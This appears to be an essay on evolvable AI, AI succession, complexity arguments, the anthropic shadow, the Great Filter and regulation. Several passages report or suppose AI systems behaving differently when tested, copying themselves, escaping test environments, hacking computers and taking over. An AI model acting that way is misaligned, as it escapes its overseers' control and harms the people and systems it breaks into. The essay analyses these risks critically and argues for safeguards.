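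In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. The distinction is much like Boudry and Friederich's. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

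An AI can pass every test and still fail often in use. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. An AI that passes 10,000 tests could therefore still fail about once in 3,300 uses. If people used it a billion times a day, that would be about 300,000 failures a day. The true rate may be even higher, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

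In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders chose animals by visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a fault in an AI model, unlike viciousness in a single dog, can be present in every copy at the same time.

Boudry and Friederich also point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite fierce competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and regulators set standards for everyone. Both cases are good evidence that competition doesn't have to erode safety. But engineers made aircraft safer largely by investigating crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. That method works for AI only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and that its designers understand it less well.

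They also disagree about how close feral AI is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do it. Copying removes one obstacle to evolution, which also needs inherited differences and many generations. Boudry replies that today's AIs have no evolved drives and only appear to deceive, because their own survival isn't at stake. One commenter objected that OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models needed only a task and enough skill to do that, not a survival instinct. Boudry grants that something can do great harm without intending to, as a virus does.

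He finds some reassurance in biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But there are worrying exceptions, such as a fungus that attacks the skin of amphibians. It has probably driven about 90 species to extinction, partly because it can persist in tougher species after the vulnerable ones have gone. An AI would have a reason to keep people alive while it still needed them to run its power stations, but it might not if it had capable robots.

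People could also lose control even if no AI is selfish or seizes power. *Instrumental succession* (2026) describes a gradual transfer of agency to AI, and warns against assuming that engineered systems will behave like evolved ones. If machines make better decisions, people may hand over one decision after another until they can't easily take them back.

### Should AI succeed us?

Some writers think that AI may replace humanity and that this could be good. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, divides the history of the universe into ages of particles, stars, life and design, the last of which is just beginning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI or enhanced humans is more or less inevitable. His reasons were that nobody can set a single course for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence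 works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will eventually gain the most power.

This is a better argument for inevitability than Chaisson's, because it relies on how people behave rather than on a cosmic trend. Its weakest step is the link between intelligence and power. The most intelligent people don't usually run countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it has between humans and gorillas. The lack of a world government also doesn't rule out agreements among the few countries that can build the most advanced AI.

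Whether succession would be good is a separate question. Sutton suggests that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. But proud parents don't usually expect their children to kill them, so even on this view it matters a great deal how the succession happens.

The podcast host Daniel Faggella puts the question of value first. In *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, he interviews Smart for a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer it to decide the future instead of humanity. In his view, its worth depends on whether it is conscious and whether it can keep expanding what life is able to do, so he doesn't assume that whatever comes next will be good.

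Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. If people handed the future to a machine that felt nothing, the mistake might be permanent, because there might be nobody left to notice it.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, makes a thermodynamic argument. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, drew on Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by an outside energy source can organise itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more energy. They concluded that the universe favours civilizations that capture and use ever more energy, and that people should promote this growth.

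The physics doesn't go that far. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, a basic result in this field is

P(change) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat that the change releases into the surroundings. This compares a change with its own reverse, and explains why ash doesn't turn back into wood. To compare two different futures, England's theory also has to take into account how easily the system can reach each one, so the future that releases more heat isn't always the likelier one.

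Even if a future that dissipates more energy were likelier, it might not be better. A kilogram of dry wood that burns in an hour releases about 5,000 watts, more than 50,000 times as much as a kilogram of living plants uses on average. An accelerationist could answer that a growing civilization will dissipate more energy than a fire in the long run. That may be true, but it would also be true of a civilization of machines that had killed everyone.

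### Christian's hope for stewardship

Christian is more cautious. He argues that people are very good at learning and that sharing knowledge has taught them to collaborate across the planet, so they should be able to work out how to avoid disaster and then do it. He says there are "no guarantees", though he believes things will turn out well.

There is some evidence for this. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. But that problem developed over decades, and substitutes were fairly cheap. People have understood the danger of greenhouse gases for about as long but have acted much more slowly. Collective learning also works largely by trial and error, so it is least reliable when people might not survive their first serious error.

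Christian's explanation of human power suggests a risk that his essay doesn't mention. He attributes our control of the planet to collective learning, and AI systems may become better at it than we are. Once a developer trains a model to program, every copy of it can program, whereas people each have to learn separately. If sharing and accumulating knowledge made humans dominant, machines that do it faster could become dominant in turn.

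### A rise in complexity can leave people out

To conclude that something is good because the universe tends towards it, we need an extra premise, such as "whatever the universe tends towards is good". Hardly anyone would accept that premise if they applied it consistently. The best-established trend in physics is the growth of entropy, and nobody thinks this obliges them to break things.

Smart and the accelerationists need a premise of this kind, and so does Chaisson when he moves from "could not" to "should not". Christian and Hendrycks don't, because both judge outcomes by what happens to people. Faggella also judges outcomes directly, but by a standard that doesn't require people to survive.

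Complexity can also rise while species disappear. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid struck what is now Mexico, and roughly three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except some birds. The largest mammals to survive in what is now Colorado were about the size of rats. Within 700,000 years, some mammals there weighed around 50 kilograms, and whales, bats and people evolved later. On a graph of the most complex thing on Earth, the extinction would be a brief dip followed by a long rise. It was still a catastrophe for the animals that died, and the species that died out left no descendants to take part in the rise.

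AI could also increase total complexity even if humanity disappeared. Suppose we could measure complexity, and human society scored 100 and machines 50. If people then vanished and the machines' score rose to 300, the total would have doubled from 150, which is consistent with both Chaisson's trend and Smart's.

Smart replies that older networks don't disappear when new ones emerge, and at the broadest level he is right. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals, and animals survived the arrival of people. But he also writes that life's networks are immortal while individuals and species are not, and humanity is a species. In another reply to the same commenter, he says that the fall of the Western Roman Empire was not much of a fall for the network. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people at its height and well under a tenth as many a few centuries later. If AI had a similar effect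 on humanity, the network might do very well even as the human population collapsed.

### What survivors can't see

Every history of complexity comes from people whose ancestors survived. If 1,024 inhabited planets each went through ten dangerous periods, and each period had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet, one planet's inhabitants would survive on average. Their historians would find ten crises and ten escapes, and might conclude that life always survives. If each period had been 99 percent safe, the inhabitants of about 926 planets would have survived, and their historians would have found the same record.

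Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagreed in 2024, arguing that our survival is evidence that the dangers were small, because survival is much more likely if they were. They disagree about whether people can treat their own existence as an ordinary observation, which philosophers haven't settled.

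Even if Thomas is right, a good survival record is evidence only about past dangers. Our ancestors survived volcanoes, asteroids and plagues, but never faced machines more capable than themselves. Smaller accidents are better evidence because people live through them and can count them. Astronomers can also study asteroid impacts on the Moon, where the craters would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. We have no equivalent for AI, since we know of no other planet where anyone built it.

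Chaisson's data have the same limitation. His claim that energy rate density doesn't fall covers only "surviving systems", which leaves out those that didn't survive, the ones most relevant to people worried about extinction. Smart says that well-built networks always progress, but unless he can identify a well-built network before it succeeds, no outcome could disprove this claim.

### The silent sky as a warning

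If civilizations often arise but never spread, something may be stopping them. Robin Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter in the 1990s, and pointed out that it could lie in our future. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that the filter might be AI, which could end a typical civilization within about 200 years of its developing advanced technology.

AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would replace one possible source of visible activity with another, probably a more energetic one, so it would not explain the silence. Suppose 1,000 civilizations built AI and half lost control of it. For at least even odds that none of those 500 uncontrolled AIs expanded, each would need less than about a 1 in 700 chance of doing so.

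For AI to explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, it would have to fail along with its makers or stay quiet after they were gone. It could fail with them if, for instance, it helped someone start a nuclear war or brought down an economy that it still needed for spare parts and electricity. Expanding AI is compatible with the silence if it is very rare or hasn't reached us yet, but then its rarity or distance would explain the silence.

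The silence is therefore a weak warning about catastrophes that leave nothing active behind. We can learn even less from it about the outcome Hendrycks fears most, in which AI takes over and thrives. If civilizations are common, the lack of visible expansion is some evidence that such AIs rarely spread through space, but they might still have killed everyone on their home planets. It is also quite likely that civilizations are very rare, in which case we can learn almost nothing about AI from an empty sky.

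### Would transcension be good for people alive today?

Transcension would be good for existing people only if they could take part or could safely decline. Smart expects people to choose to merge with AI, and for someone who wanted a longer life and a larger mind, that might be wonderful. But the hypothesis is about civilizations, so it would be just as true if only the machines went inward, whether people were left behind unharmed or did not survive.

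Those who declined to take part would still need somewhere to live, and they couldn't stay on Earth if the machines used it as raw material. If the Earth were compressed into a black hole, its radius would be about nine millimetres.

Even those who merged with AI might lose more than they expected. Smart writes that as people fuse with their personal AIs, a small part of them will become more immortal while they archive most of the rest. A person might see this as growing up or as a slow death, depending on what they think makes them the same person over time. A gradual process that people could stop or reverse would be much easier to accept than one that rivals or employers pushed them into.

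Lloyd estimated that computers would need about 250 years to reach the limits of physics even if Moore's law continued, so most people alive today would never see the end state unless medicine greatly extended their lives. The hypothesis doesn't address whether the years before then will be safe, which is what matters to them.

### Which policies should change

The table takes each claim as true and asks what governments and developers should then do differently.

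| If this were true | What should change |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the growth of machines | Give up on halting machines altogether, but still choose which ones to build and how fast |
| Complex networks become ethical by themselves | Relax some safety training, once tests have confirmed that AI behaves well without it |
| Selection favours selfish AI when people lose control of copying | Restrict AI that copies itself, and reduce the pressure to race |
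| AI could be a worthy successor | Agree on tests of worth, and get people's consent before handing over power |
| Collective learning can manage the planet | Share reports of accidents and safety research, and negotiate international rules |
| All advanced civilizations transcend | Almost nothing about AI now |

Only the claim that complexity brings ethics would justify less caution, and there is very little evidence for it. Being wrong about it would also do far more harm than testing it.

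The clearest policy conflict is over central control. Smart opposes any fixed set of laws or AI designs and thinks that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the "reproduction" of AI under absolute central control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute in Hungary. Complete control is probably impossible, because anyone can already download and copy many capable models. But a narrower rule could satisfy much of both demands. Governments could forbid a personal AI to copy itself onto other people's computers, which it doesn't need to do to serve its owner, and still leave people free to run many different AIs.

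Müller and colleagues defend immediate regulation with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that people have used this principle to block nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that this has done great harm to lives and health. The objection is reasonable against broad bans, since delaying useful AI would also do harm. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, which very few people would lose anything by and which Boudry also supports.

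To enforce it, regulators would need to know which systems it covers. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, with measurable thresholds. The assessment might test whether an agent can copy itself to a new machine, whether the copies differ in ways they pass on, and whether anything other than a person decides which copies survive. An agent that meets all three conditions is no longer domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.
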